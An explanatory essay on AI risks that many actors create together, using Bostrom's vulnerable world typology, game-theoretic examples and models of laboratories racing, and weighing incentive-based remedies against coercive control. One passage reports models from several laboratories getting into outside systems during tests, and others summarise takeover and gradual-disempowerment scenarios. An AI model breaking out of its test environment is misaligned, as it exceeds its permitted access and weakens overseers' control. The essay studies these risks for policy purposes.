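# Choosing remedies for AI risks that many actors create together: changing incentives or imposing control

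## Harms with many authors, and two ways to prevent them

Some harms come from many people who each contribute a little and don't want the result. Global warming is a well-known example. People burn fuel to drive to work, heat their houses and make steel, and warming is a side effect. No single driver causes a measurable part of the warming or could stop it by staying at home.

Some risks from artificial intelligence (AI) may have the same structure. Many companies build AI systems and many more use them. Each can gain by skipping a precaution, and the small risks that each accepts may add up to a large one that none would have chosen. Governments can respond by changing what the risky act costs or earns, or by stopping people from doing it. Most of the ideas relevant to this choice are older than AI.

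### Why nobody stops

An externality is a harm or benefit that an action brings to people other than the one who acts. A driver gets the whole benefit of a trip but bears only a tiny share of the climate damage, and the rest of the damage is an externality. Restraint has a positive externality, because a driver who stays at home benefits everyone else slightly but bears the whole loss of the trip.

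An invented game shows how this affects behaviour. Two firms each decide whether to take a shortcut, such as releasing a product without an expensive test. Each shortcut earns 3 for the firm that takes it but does harm worth 4, split equally between the two firms. In each cell below, the first firm's result comes first.

| | Second firm restrains | Second firm takes the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| **First firm restrains** | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
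| **First firm takes the shortcut** | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

If the second firm holds back, the first firm gets 1 from taking the shortcut and 0 from holding back. If the second firm takes the shortcut, the first gets −1 from taking it too and −2 from holding back. The first firm does better with the shortcut in both cases, and the second firm can reason the same way, so both end up with −1 when both could have had 0. Neither firm is stupid or malicious, and explaining the table to them would not change their payoffs.

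Game theorists call this game the prisoner's dilemma. It is one of a wider class of collective action problems, in which each member of a group does best for itself by acting in a way that leaves the whole group worse off. Free riding means benefiting from others' restraint without restraining oneself. In the bottom-left cell, the first firm free rides and collects 1 because the second holds back. A firm with no wish to exploit its rival may still take the shortcut for fear of being left with −2.

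Larger numbers make the problem worse. Let *n* firms share all harm equally, let a shortcut earn *g* for the firm that takes it, and let it do total harm *h*. The firm bears only *h/n* of that harm, so it goes ahead whenever *g* > *h/n*. The group as a whole loses whenever *g* < *h*. Private and common interest therefore conflict whenever *g* lies between *h/n* and *h*. With two firms and a harm of 4, that range runs from 2 to 4. With a thousand firms it runs from 0.004 to 4, which means that even a petty gain is enough to tempt each of them into something that costs the group far more than it earns. (Real firms differ in size and deal with one another repeatedly, which sometimes helps them cooperate. The game leaves both facts out.)

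### The vulnerable world hypothesis

People live with many collective action problems, such as traffic jams. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether technology might create some that would devastate civilization. His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make such devastation extremely likely, unless the world first moves far enough out of what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition".

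That condition roughly describes the world today, and it has three features. States cannot police well enough to reliably stop individuals and small groups before they act. States also have no reliable way to solve problems that require all of them to cooperate, especially when vital security interests are at stake. Finally, people's motives vary widely. A great many actors pursue money, power, status or convenience, while a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if doing so badly hurt them too.

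He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than 50% that lasts longer than a decade. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of humanity. He chose this threshold because he wanted to know when the consequences of carrying on as now would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic countermeasures, and he thinks a disaster well short of extinction could do so.

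Bostrom does not claim that the hypothesis is true. He calls it an open question, though he adds that confidence in its falsehood would be unreasonable on present evidence. His paper has been useful mainly for its sorting of the ways in which a technology could prove ruinous:

- Type-0 ("surprising strangelets", after a physics experiment that unexpectedly converts the Earth into strange matter): a technology hides a danger, and people devastate civilization by accident although they were well coordinated and believed the benefits outweighed the costs.
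- Type-1 ("easy nukes"): a technology makes mass destruction so easy that the few people who want it can bring it about.
- Type-2a ("safe first strike"): powerful actors have the ability to devastate civilization and also have incentives to use it.
- Type-2b ("worse global warming"): very many actors each stand to gain from "some slightly damaging action", and the damage adds up to devastation.

The last type's nickname refers to an imagined Earth whose climate responds several times more strongly to carbon dioxide, so that ordinary driving and farming lead to 15 or 20 degrees of warming. Type-1 is very different because its harms come from people with very unusual aims. In both Type-2 cases, the harmful act appeals to normal people in a position to commit it, so incentives are an obvious place to intervene.

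Bostrom argues that persuading people to behave better would achieve little. He imagines a private action, open to almost everyone, that saves each person who takes it a fraction *X* of annual income, and supposes that civilization collapses if half the world's population takes it. At *X* = 0 few people would bother. More give in as *X* rises, and he guesses that less than 1% of income might be enough to tempt half of humanity, given how little most people donate to global charity. If a huge moral improvement doubled the tempting amount from 1% to 2%, it would prevent the collapse only if the actual gain were between 1% and 2%. The 1% figure is uncertain, and Bostrom notes that people may sacrifice more to avoid doing harm than to do good. But the argument depends only on the weaker premise that the gains on offer could vary much more than human generosity does. Bostrom also thinks that caution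 by one actor alone would do basically nothing against a Type-2b vulnerability.

AI risks can fit more than one type. Bostrom classifies a race to build superintelligent machines as Type-2a, because a leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and giving up its lead to a rival willing to take greater risks. Risks that build up across thousands of companies and millions of users look more like Type-2b.

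### Changing incentives or imposing control

An incentive-shifting remedy is a rule that leaves an action open but changes what the actor gains or loses by taking it. Examples include liability for damage, taxes and trade penalties. Coercive control prevents the action in advance through surveillance, refusal of permission, seizure or force.

The game with two firms shows how changing incentives differs from coercive control. Suppose a government charges 2 for each shortcut, which equals the harm the shortcut does to the other firm. If the second firm chooses restraint, the first now gets −1 from the shortcut and 0 from restraint. If the second takes the shortcut, the first gets −3 from the shortcut and −2 from restraint. Restraint is now better in both cases, so the firms reach 0, 0 even though the shortcut is still allowed. A firm that could earn 5 from the shortcut would still take it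 and pay the charge, and the group would gain overall because 5 exceeds the total harm of 4. Coercive control removes the shortcut as an option, so even a firm that could earn 5 from it has to hold back.

Both approaches can fail. The charge has to be large enough. At 0.5, both firms still take the shortcut and the government only collects revenue. A charge also works only on people who care about what they stand to lose. Bostrom argues that deterrence would be inadequate against the apocalyptic residual even if every culprit were certain to be caught. Control does not depend on the actor's motives, but the authorities have to find out about the act before it happens, and they block harmless or valuable acts when they misjudge.

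The two families are not sharply separated, because governments back nearly every incentive they create with force. A court that awards damages can send officers to seize the property of a company that refuses to pay. A tariff leaves a foreign country free to stay outside an agreement, but customs officials can impound the goods of an importer who ignores the tariff. The difference is that an incentive lets someone who is willing to bear the cost lawfully go ahead.

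Mandatory standards fall between changing incentives and imposing control, and which they resemble more depends largely on the penalty. Suppose a rule requires every AI system to pass a safety test before release. If the only sanction is a fine of one million dollars, a company that expects to earn a billion from an early release will treat the fine as a price. If a regulator can block the release, the same rule is a form of control. Bostrom's more modest proposals for biotechnology, such as licences and background checks for staff in some laboratories, also fall between the two.

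His general remedies rely much more on control. They are policing good enough to stop almost any individual in advance, and global governance strong enough to compel reluctant states. He grants, however, that where damage builds up slowly, the authorities can hold polluters to account afterwards.

### Monitoring and surveillance

Both kinds of remedy depend on information, but people arguing about them often confuse monitoring, which means checking a few stated facts about firms or facilities, with surveillance, which means watching what individual people do.

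Bostrom's paper contains a good example of each. He suggests that a small number of closely monitored companies could supply synthetic DNA as a service, so that not everyone who wants some needs to own a synthesis machine. Inspectors would then have a short list of premises to visit. At the other extreme he describes a "High-tech Panopticon", in which every person wears a device around the neck with cameras and microphones, software classifies what the wearer is doing, and officers look at anything suspicious. He calculates that at about $140 per person per year such a system would cost less than 1% of world output. (The device is called a "freedom tag", and he confirms that the Orwellian ring is intentional.)

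Whether a remedy requires watching people is a separate question from whether it uses incentives or control. A tax on emissions is a pure incentive, but someone still has to measure the emissions. Licensing a laboratory is a form of control that may require only an occasional inspection. So showing that a remedy needs monitoring does not show that it needs surveillance of people. Some measures blur the boundary. Background checks on laboratory staff, for example, concern individuals, although only a few of them and only in connection with their work.

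### Who builds AI, and who uses it

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes largely from training, in which software adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) until it performs well on large amounts of data. Compute is the computing power used to train and run models, often measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A frontier developer is a company or state project that trains the most capable models of its time. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published. Anyone with suitable hardware can run it, and the developer cannot take back the copies.

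The research organisation Epoch AI regards training compute as a useful proxy for what a model can do. The European Union's AI Act relies on the same connection, using a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that pose "systemic risks". Training compute suits monitoring because it is a single stated figure for each model.

Frontier development is concentrated in a few companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of the H100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia. A developer with a million H100 equivalents could simultaneously carry out dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

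| Developer | Median estimate, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

These five have only part of the world's AI compute, and it is not clear that they have most of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) tentatively puts their combined share at probably less than half at the end of 2025. The later medians add up to about 6.1 million H100 equivalents. That is 38% of the world total if 16 million were in operation, which is the May article's reference figure, but 51% if chips take longer to install and the total was only 12 million. These figures support only a rough estimate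 of between a third and a half.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute from cloud companies. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A regulator that wants a small number of places to check could therefore start with chip owners as well as developers.

The frontier is also concentrated in one country. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite measure of model performance, since 2023 came from the United States, with Chinese models an average of seven months behind. Competition can still be strong among a few competitors. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, first place on the index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median model stayed there for about seven weeks.

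AI use is much more dispersed than frontier development, and open-weight models disperse it further. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026), these models have been about four months behind the best closed models since January. Bloomberg Opinion's *Anthropic's IPO Dreams May Be Eclipsed By the Cloud* cites a September 2026 survey of 200 companies in which open-weight models accounted for more than a third of enterprise use, measured in tokens (the fragments of text that models process), up from 23% a year earlier.

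The number of frontier developers may not stay small. In *Who Wins AI?*, the policy researcher Maximilian Gahntz (2026) describes four ways the market could develop. In one, each generation of models needs more capital than the last, and the field remains limited to the largest technology companies. In another, the cost of training capable models falls sharply and many more companies catch up.

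## Deciding whether an AI risk really comes from many small contributions

An unintended harm can come from a single actor as well as from many small contributions. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) use "systemic risks" to mean threats that no single actor intended and that emerge as AI becomes part of complex social systems, such as mass unemployment and the concentration of power. They add that responsibility for these risks is spread across so many actors that ordinary ways of holding people to account are inadequate. But a single company could also cause a disaster by accident, and a charge designed for thousands of small polluters would be a poor way to prevent it. Someone choosing a remedy therefore needs to know how the harm would come about, as well as whether anyone would intend it.

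Bostrom gives definitions rather than a checklist, but four questions follow from them:

1. How many actors can contribute?
2. How much harm can one of them do alone?
3. Would people with ordinary motives do it?
4. Does the harm grow smoothly, or does it jump at some threshold?

A risk is Type-2b if many actors with ordinary motives each do little harm, but the combined harm would devastate civilization. Whether the harm grows smoothly matters less for classifying the risk than for deciding which remedy to use and when.

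### What the answers indicate

The number of actors means the number of separate decision-makers, which can be much smaller than the number of users. If ten thousand firms run a model with a safety setting that only its developer can change, the developer is the only decision-maker for that setting.

Type-2a and Type-2b cases differ in how much harm one actor can do alone. In a Type-2a case, some actor can devastate civilization by itself, while a Type-2b case doesn't require such an actor. A simple test is to imagine that all actors but one stop. One remaining nuclear power could still destroy a great many cities (Type-2a), but one remaining coal plant would not overheat the planet (Type-2b).

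A small chance of causing an enormous harm is different from a small harm, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose, using invented figures, that five laboratories each run an independent 2% risk of causing the same catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them causes it is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. If a hundred firms each run an independent 0.1% risk, the chance is almost the same, about 9.5%. In both cases, any one actor could cause the whole catastrophe, whereas no single driver could cause global warming. Five powerful laboratories fit the definition of Type-2a, but the definitions do not clearly classify the hundred firms, because each firm's expected harm is small even though it could cause a catastrophe.

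Whether a risk comes from many small contributions affects how many exceptions a remedy can have and still work. Bostrom says that in his imagined climate disaster it would be acceptable for a few polluters to escape the rules. If a safety rule cut the risk each actor creates to a twentieth of its previous level, with one holdout unaffected, the total risk from a hundred firms would fall from 9.5% to about 0.6%, and the holdout would account for roughly a sixth of what remained. With five laboratories, the total would fall from 9.6% to only 2.4%, and the holdout would account for more than four-fifths.

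One test of whether a risk comes from ordinary motives is whether it would persist if only one in a million of the people able to take the harmful action did so. Global warming, for example, would no longer be a problem. If the danger would persist, a few people with very unusual aims are enough to cause it, and the case is closer to Type-1.

Finally, the way harm grows as contributions add up affects how much warning people get. If it grows smoothly, preventing any one act reduces the harm, and early damage warns people of what is coming. If serious harm begins only past a threshold, there may be no such warning. Bostrom imagines greenhouse gases building up with little visible effect before temperatures rise sharply. In that case, a government that waited for damage before charging emitters for it would act too late.

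### Why appeals to altruism achieve little

Bostrom's example also has a threshold. Civilization collapses if half of humanity does a tempting act that saves them part of their income, so the outcome depends on how large a saving it takes to tempt the median person. A moral campaign that raised this from 1% to 2% of income would prevent collapse only if the actual saving fell in between. Suppose nobody knows how large the saving will be, and it is equally likely to fall in each tenfold range between 0.1% and 100% of income. The chance that it falls between 1% and 2% is then log₁₀(2)/3, or about 10%. There is a 33% chance that the saving is too small to tempt half of humanity even without the campaign, and a 57% chance that it exceeds 2% and civilization collapses anyway. The campaign would be more likely to help if savings clustered just above 1%, but there is no particular reason to expect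 that.

Understanding the stakes would probably not lead enough people to refrain. In a population of 8 billion, someone who treats every possible number of other participants as equally likely would put the chance that her own decision tips the balance at about 1 in 8 billion. Her own expected loss from the collapse is then negligible, so self-interest favours taking the money. The expected loss to everyone combined is roughly one person's loss of civilization, which is far worse than forgoing 1% of a year's income, so a perfectly impartial person would refrain. But few people are close to that impartial, and the appeal has to work on about half of humanity.

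Bostrom also points out that advertisers, religious organisations and schools already compete to shape what people want, but he allows that a slightly more benevolent public might support stronger government action even if individuals still gave in to temptation. This seems to be the best argument for moral persuasion against a Type-2b risk, since each person gives up much less by voting for a rule than by refraining alone. Persuasion is more promising in Type-2a cases, where changing the preferences of even a few powerful states could help a lot.

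### Four AI cases

The table applies the four questions to AI. Its answers are judgments, and some depend on how capable models become.

| Case | Separate actors | Harm one can do alone | Ordinary motives? | Shape of the harm | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few laboratories racing | A few | Possibly catastrophic | Yes | Could come in one step | Type-2a, with some features of Type-2b |
| Firms deploying agents with weak safeguards | Thousands | Usually local | Yes | Smooth unless failures spread | Type-2b if the total is devastating |
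| People handing decisions to AI | Millions | Almost none | Yes | Possibly a point of no return | Type-2b |
| Release of open-weight models | A few publishers, many users | Depends on the model | Yes for publishers, not for all users | Jumps at the first release | Mixed, sometimes Type-1 |

### Laboratories racing to build very capable systems

Only a few laboratories can train the most capable models, and they hurry for ordinary reasons such as profit and fear of a rival. So whether the risk counts as one that comes from many small contributions depends mostly on how much harm a single laboratory could do.

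Bostrom uses a variation on the first nuclear test to explain why he classifies such gambles as Type-2a. In his hypothetical, the Manhattan Project scientists calculate a 1% chance that the explosion will ignite the atmosphere, and they need ten more years of study to be sure. They would presumably want humanity to wait, but they might still go ahead for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. Nobody wants the disaster, but incentives push powerful actors to risk it. Bostrom counts the risk they impose on everyone else as an externality, just as he would count certain damage.

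The race between AI laboratories is a mixed case because not all of its harm comes from many small contributions. A laboratory that cuts a week of testing may release a model that is only slightly more prone to error, while giving its rivals a reason to cut their own tests. As long as no single model could cause a catastrophe, these cuts differ from Type-2b only in the number of actors.

If one training run could be catastrophic, partial compliance is no longer enough, as the calculation with one holdout shows. Charging for damage afterwards also becomes much less useful, because the damage might be irreparable. But a government can deal individually with five laboratories, which it cannot do with five million users. If one laboratory's leaders changed their minds, that could also matter, unless a less careful rival then took the lead.

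Experts regard the competition as dangerous. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025, in three rounds that let them read one another's reasons and revise their answers. On average, the experts gave "competitive dynamics" a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if organisations and governments carried on as before. That estimate fell to 10% or less when they assumed pragmatic mitigations, while five other risks stayed above 10%, so they seem to think policy can reduce the risk from competition.

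But the survey counted any loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic, which is far below Bostrom's threshold for devastation. It also asked about races between developers and races between states together, and its definition covers harm from one unsafe system as well as from many. The 16.6% is therefore weak evidence on whether the race is Type-2a or Type-2b. Saeri and colleagues caution that their figures summarise expert beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

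When models from several laboratories get into outside systems during tests, this is evidence that the laboratories are taking similar risks in parallel. One such accident could reflect one laboratory's carelessness, but several suggest a common cause. That cause may not be competition. The laboratories might all have misjudged their models or made the same error in setting up the tests, and a laboratory without rivals could make either mistake. Evidence that they knew of a safer procedure and skipped it to save time would greatly strengthen the case that competition caused the accidents.

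Several break-ins would not show that the damage accumulates. If the victims repair the damage each time, ten break-ins may leave the world about as safe as one does, unless each makes the next more likely or more harmful. They are also weak evidence about the chance that a single future accident will be catastrophic, and that chance determines whether the risk is Type-2a or Type-2b.

### Firms deploying agents with weak safeguards

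An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. A firm that gives an agent wide access to its files and accounts saves staff time, but its customers and business partners bear some of the damage if the agent goes wrong. The July 2026 essay *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* describes the same problem in ordinary software. A security flaw costs the developer nothing until someone exploits it, and even then other people often bear the cost. New features bring in money more directly, so developers spend too little on security.

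Saeri and colleagues found a similar split across AI risks in general. Their experts judged AI users and the public most vulnerable, but assigned most responsibility to governance bodies and developers of general-purpose AI.

There are thousands of such firms, their motives are ordinary, and most can do only local harm alone, which points to Type-2b. It is much less clear that their combined harm would devastate civilization. If a thousand firms each lose their customers' records, the total cost is very large, but this is an ordinary externality that governments can address without accepting anything like the vulnerable world hypothesis.

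*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes how a fault in one model might cause failures in systems that depend on it, and how errors grow as other systems build on false outputs. If failures spread this way, it is more plausible that they add up to devastating harm, but it may also change who counts as the actor. If thousands of firms fail together because they use the same faulty model, the model's developer made the decision that mattered most. A remedy aimed at the developer would then address the problem more directly than thousands of separate penalties for the firms.

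Firms may also become less tempted to take shortcuts. The July 2026 essay argues that cheap AI programming reduces the conflict between fixing flaws and adding features, and that AI could give even small organisations constant security monitoring. In the earlier game, this lowers *g*, the firm's gain from a shortcut. With thousands of firms, however, *g* would have to become tiny before they gave up shortcuts voluntarily, so cheaper security would probably reduce the problem without removing it.

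### Handing over decisions bit by bit

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose control of its future without any sudden jump in AI capabilities or any plot by AI systems. It holds that economies and states serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also, less obviously, because these institutions need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Labour has received around 60% of American output for over a century. If AI did most of the work, money would no longer flow mainly to workers, and a government funded by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens.

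Each step towards this outcome can be attractive to whoever takes it. A firm whose managers check every decision may lose business to one that lets AI systems decide faster. People who expect machines to take over a skill stop learning it, and employers stop teaching it, which makes machines more likely to take it over. Kulveit and colleagues expect those who resist such pressures to eventually lose out to those who don't.

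This is probably the clearest Type-2b case of the four, if the argument is right. Millions of people contribute, no ordinary contributor does noticeable harm, and nobody needs an unusual motive. But unlike a tonne of carbon dioxide, which adds to warming whoever emits it, handing one decision to an AI system may do no harm, or may be an improvement. The harm comes when almost everyone does the same and people lose bargaining power. A government that wanted to charge for this would struggle to work out which decisions to charge for and how much. Companies might also have used their growing wealth to influence its policy.

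Under Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" hypothesis, small disruptions from AI gradually weaken society until a trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. She compares these disruptions to greenhouse gas emissions, each of which seems minor. She contrasts this with the "decisive" hypothesis, in which one abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. In her illustrative accumulative scenario, set in 2040, manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance and unemployment have already weakened institutions when an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, unrest spreads and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

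Accumulative risk and Type-2b risk overlap, but "accumulative" describes how damage develops over time, while Type-2b describes who causes it and why. Kasirzadeh's scenario includes criminals, bioterrorists and governments that spy on their citizens, and few of them are insignificant actors making small contributions for ordinary reasons. The July 2026 essay, which has a similar mixture, includes a guess that if the arrival of very capable AI goes badly, the most likely story is a "hot mess" with no single cause. But its sample story ends with a state tempted to strike its rival first, which is a clear example of Type-2a. It is more useful to classify each part of such a scenario than to give the whole scenario one label.

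Kasirzadeh considers the objection that society might not collapse beyond recovery, since past civilizations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption can spread quickly, but much weaker evidence that recovery could become impossible. She does not estimate where the critical threshold lies.

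Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts describe societies sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He argues that they include feedback that makes matters worse but omit feedback that would slow the process, such as organised resistance to AI. He somewhat overstates the omission. Kasirzadeh's diagram of rising risk allows for temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and coordinate. They conclude that people might not, because pressure in one part of society weakens the others.

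Still, the objection matters for classification, because a risk is Type-2b only if the contributions build up to devastation. If voters or workers reliably pushed back early, the same incentives would produce a smaller harm. But Jedlička compares the reaction to a bank run, in which customers who expect a failure cause one, and he thinks that the expectation of very advanced AI could by itself set off serious social conflict.

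### Releasing open-weight models

Relatively few developers can publish the weights of a very capable model, and they have ordinary reasons to do so, such as winning customers and attracting researchers. But the harm does not grow evenly with each release, because the first model with some dangerous ability makes that ability widely available, and a second similar model adds much less.

Restraint by most developers may therefore only delay publication. If ten developers each have an independent 10% chance of publishing such a model, the chance that at least one will is 65%. Bostrom discusses a related problem called the unilateralist's curse. When many actors share goals but judge the evidence differently, even a very unwise act becomes likely, because only one of them has to go ahead. This can happen even if nobody is racing or stands to profit.

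Most people who use the copies have ordinary aims, and the careless ones resemble firms that deploy agents with weak safeguards. But if a model let a lone user cause mass destruction, the risk would be a Type-1 case, because a few people want to do that.

In *AGI in a vulnerable world*, Bergal considers a future in which a great many people can build unsafe artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most mental work) before anyone can build a safe version. She thinks this is most likely if safe systems are much harder to build, if software rather than compute limits progress, and if organisations cannot keep their software secret. This situation is particularly bad because there are many actors and each can do enormous harm, so an incentive that restrained 99% of them would not be enough.

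The timing of a release still matters. The July 2026 essay argues that developers and governments will not always be able to block access to dangerous biological knowledge, because open models keep improving, and treats restrictions as a way to gain time to build better defences. Bostrom makes a similar point about scientists who say that somebody else will make a discovery if they don't. Even a month's delay can matter if a technology creates a significant risk every month until defences are ready. A developer who expects a rival to publish an equivalent model soon should therefore ask how soon, and what defenders could do in the meantime.

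## Estimating how strongly developers are pushed to race

A charge slows developers down only if it outweighs what they gain from speed, so anyone designing a remedy needs some idea of how large that gain is and where it comes from. Racing here means developing as fast as possible, and pacing means developing more slowly so that safety work can keep up.

### Three laboratories and one accident

The figures in this example are invented. Three laboratories each choose whether to move fast or slowly. A laboratory that moves fast gains $3 billion. Only $0.5 billion of that is new income from selling a product sooner. The other $2.5 billion comes from customers it takes from its two rivals, who lose $1.25 billion each.

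Each fast laboratory also adds 0.5 percentage points to the chance of an accident that would do $1 trillion of damage, an expected loss of $5 billion. Every laboratory bears 5% of the damage, whoever causes the accident, so a laboratory that speeds up adds only $0.25 billion to its own expected losses. People outside the three laboratories bear the remaining 85% of the damage.

The table gives the result for one laboratory in billions of dollars, compared with a world in which all three move slowly.

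| | No rival moves fast | One rival moves fast | Both rivals move fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| **It moves slowly** | 0 | −1.5 | −3 |
| **It moves fast** | 2.75 | 1.25 | −0.25 |

A laboratory is $2.75 billion better off moving fast whatever its rivals do, so all three move fast. Each then gains $3 billion, loses $2.5 billion to its rivals and bears $0.75 billion of the $15 billion expected loss. Each ends up $0.25 billion worse off than if all three had moved slowly, and outsiders bear the remaining $12.75 billion of the expected loss.

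The $2.5 billion is the part of a developer's gain from speed that it takes from rivals by reaching the prize first. When every developer races, these gains cancel out, because each loses to the others what it takes from them. But they are still most of each developer's reason to speed up.

In this example, a self-interested laboratory would hold back only if moving fast added more than 6 percentage points to the chance of the accident, since 5% of $1 trillion multiplied by 6% is $3 billion. If we ignore benefits to customers, society loses once the added chance exceeds 0.05 points, because only $0.5 billion of the gain is new income. The first threshold is 120 times the second, so a regulator could be very unsure about the risk and still be fairly confident that private and public interests conflict.

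### When rivals can hold back without a regulator

The example leaves out time, so each laboratory chooses once and can't respond to what the others do. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, has the same limitation. The paper, which is the starting point for much of the later modelling, shows how the value of finishing first can lead developers to sacrifice safety.

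*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change how fast their capability grows at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed *g*, also between 0 and 1. The threshold represents something like the state of safety research or how well institutions have prepared.

No disaster can happen while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Once it goes above, both firms face a shared hazard, the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens given that none has happened yet. The hazard stays the same or rises as the gap between that firm and the threshold widens. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever firm crossed the threshold.

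Until then, each firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks as its rival's capability grows, at a smaller rate β. The outcome depends on how these rates compare with the "effective hazard", a single measure of how dangerous it is to race forever from the threshold.

| Effective hazard | What the firms can settle into |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Only racing |
| Between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α | Either racing or pacing |
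| Above (1 − *g*)α | Only pacing |

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth that each firm gets when both race instead of moving at the threshold's speed. If the hazard is below this cutoff, even two firms that trusted each other completely would prefer to race. The upper cutoff is the profit growth that a leader gives up by slowing to the threshold's speed while its rival continues at full speed. If the hazard is above this cutoff, a leader would slow down for a while even if it didn't expect its rival to do the same.

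When the effective hazard is between the two cutoffs, the result depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with α = 2, β = 1, *g* = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3, which give cutoffs of 0.5 and 1. They set the effective hazard at 0.9. By their formulas, two tied firms each get a value of 0.400 per unit of current profit if both pace forever, and 0.345 if both race forever. But if one firm has a small lead and its rival always races, the leader gets 0.3396 by pacing until the rival catches up and 0.3448 by racing immediately. Pacing is worse for the leader because it loses its lead and gains only a short period of safety.

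This is a different problem from the one the three laboratories have. They would move fast even if they were certain that their rivals would not, whereas a firm in the middle region would pace if it were confident that its rival would do so too. A threat can create that confidence. Both firms pace, and if either speeds up, both race forever afterwards. Fudenberg and Koh show that this works whenever joint pacing is worth at least as much to each firm as joint racing, provided that the hazard is not so high that the threat to race stops being credible. (It works less well when firms can hide their progress for a while.)

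Faster safety progress, more patient firms and a higher hazard all favour pacing. A higher hazard does so because, in the model, a disaster destroys both firms. A firm that expected to bear only a small part of the damage, or thought the danger exaggerated, could still race however great the risk to everyone else. "Low hazard" here means a low risk to the firms' profits, not necessarily to the public. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took society's losses into account.

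If capabilities are already far above the safety threshold, firms race even under the strategy that would otherwise lead them to pace, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean too much lost growth and too long a period of exposure. Restraint that would have been stable early on may therefore be unattainable later, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

### Splitting the pressure into parts

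*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to measure how much each motive contributes to racing. Its model covers a "takeoff period" that begins with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three laboratories chooses what share of its compute to spend on making its models more capable, spends another 5% on safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers.

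A laboratory that spends less on capability research reaches advanced AI later. The delay gives safety researchers more time to learn before the most dangerous models exist, but it also prolongs exposure to each risky model along the way. A catastrophe at any laboratory wipes out the potential earnings of all three laboratories. If no catastrophe occurs, one laboratory wins a commercial prize worth half the industry's final value, and those that arrive earlier are more likely to win it.

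The decision comes down to one more month of delay. Suppose that the month would reduce the total hazard by some amount. How large must that reduction be before a laboratory accepts the delay? Gan calls the answer its hurdle and builds it up from three parts:

1. **Discounting.** Under a common rule, which binds every laboratory at once, nobody gains or loses ground by waiting. The only cost is that profits arrive a month later. At a discount rate of 3% a year, this gives a hurdle of 0.25% a month.
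2. **Unpaid hazard.** A laboratory that decides alone bears only a third of the losses that its own speed imposes on the industry, because the other two bear the rest. It therefore wants a reduction three times as large, or 0.75%. The extra 0.50% is the unpaid hazard.
3. **The contest for the prize.** A month's delay also worsens the laboratory's odds of winning, which costs it 2.5% of its expected payoff. Since it counts only a third of the hazard, this cost is tripled too, which adds 7.5%.

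The sum is 8.25%, which Gan rounds to 8.3%. In symbols, the hurdle is *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π, where *N* = 3 is the number of laboratories, *r* = 0.25% is the monthly discount rate, κ = 0.075 measures how much a month's lead improves the odds, and π = 0.5 is the prize's share of the industry's value. A racing laboratory's hurdle is 33 times the hurdle under a common rule.

The difference in hurdles leads to very different speeds:

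| | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They choose separately, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule that may delay arrival by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

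Spending more on safety lowers the chance of catastrophe both with racing and under a common rule, but it doesn't eliminate the difference between them. If every laboratory had to spend 25% of its compute on safety research, the chance would be 53.6% with racing and 4.1% under a common rule.

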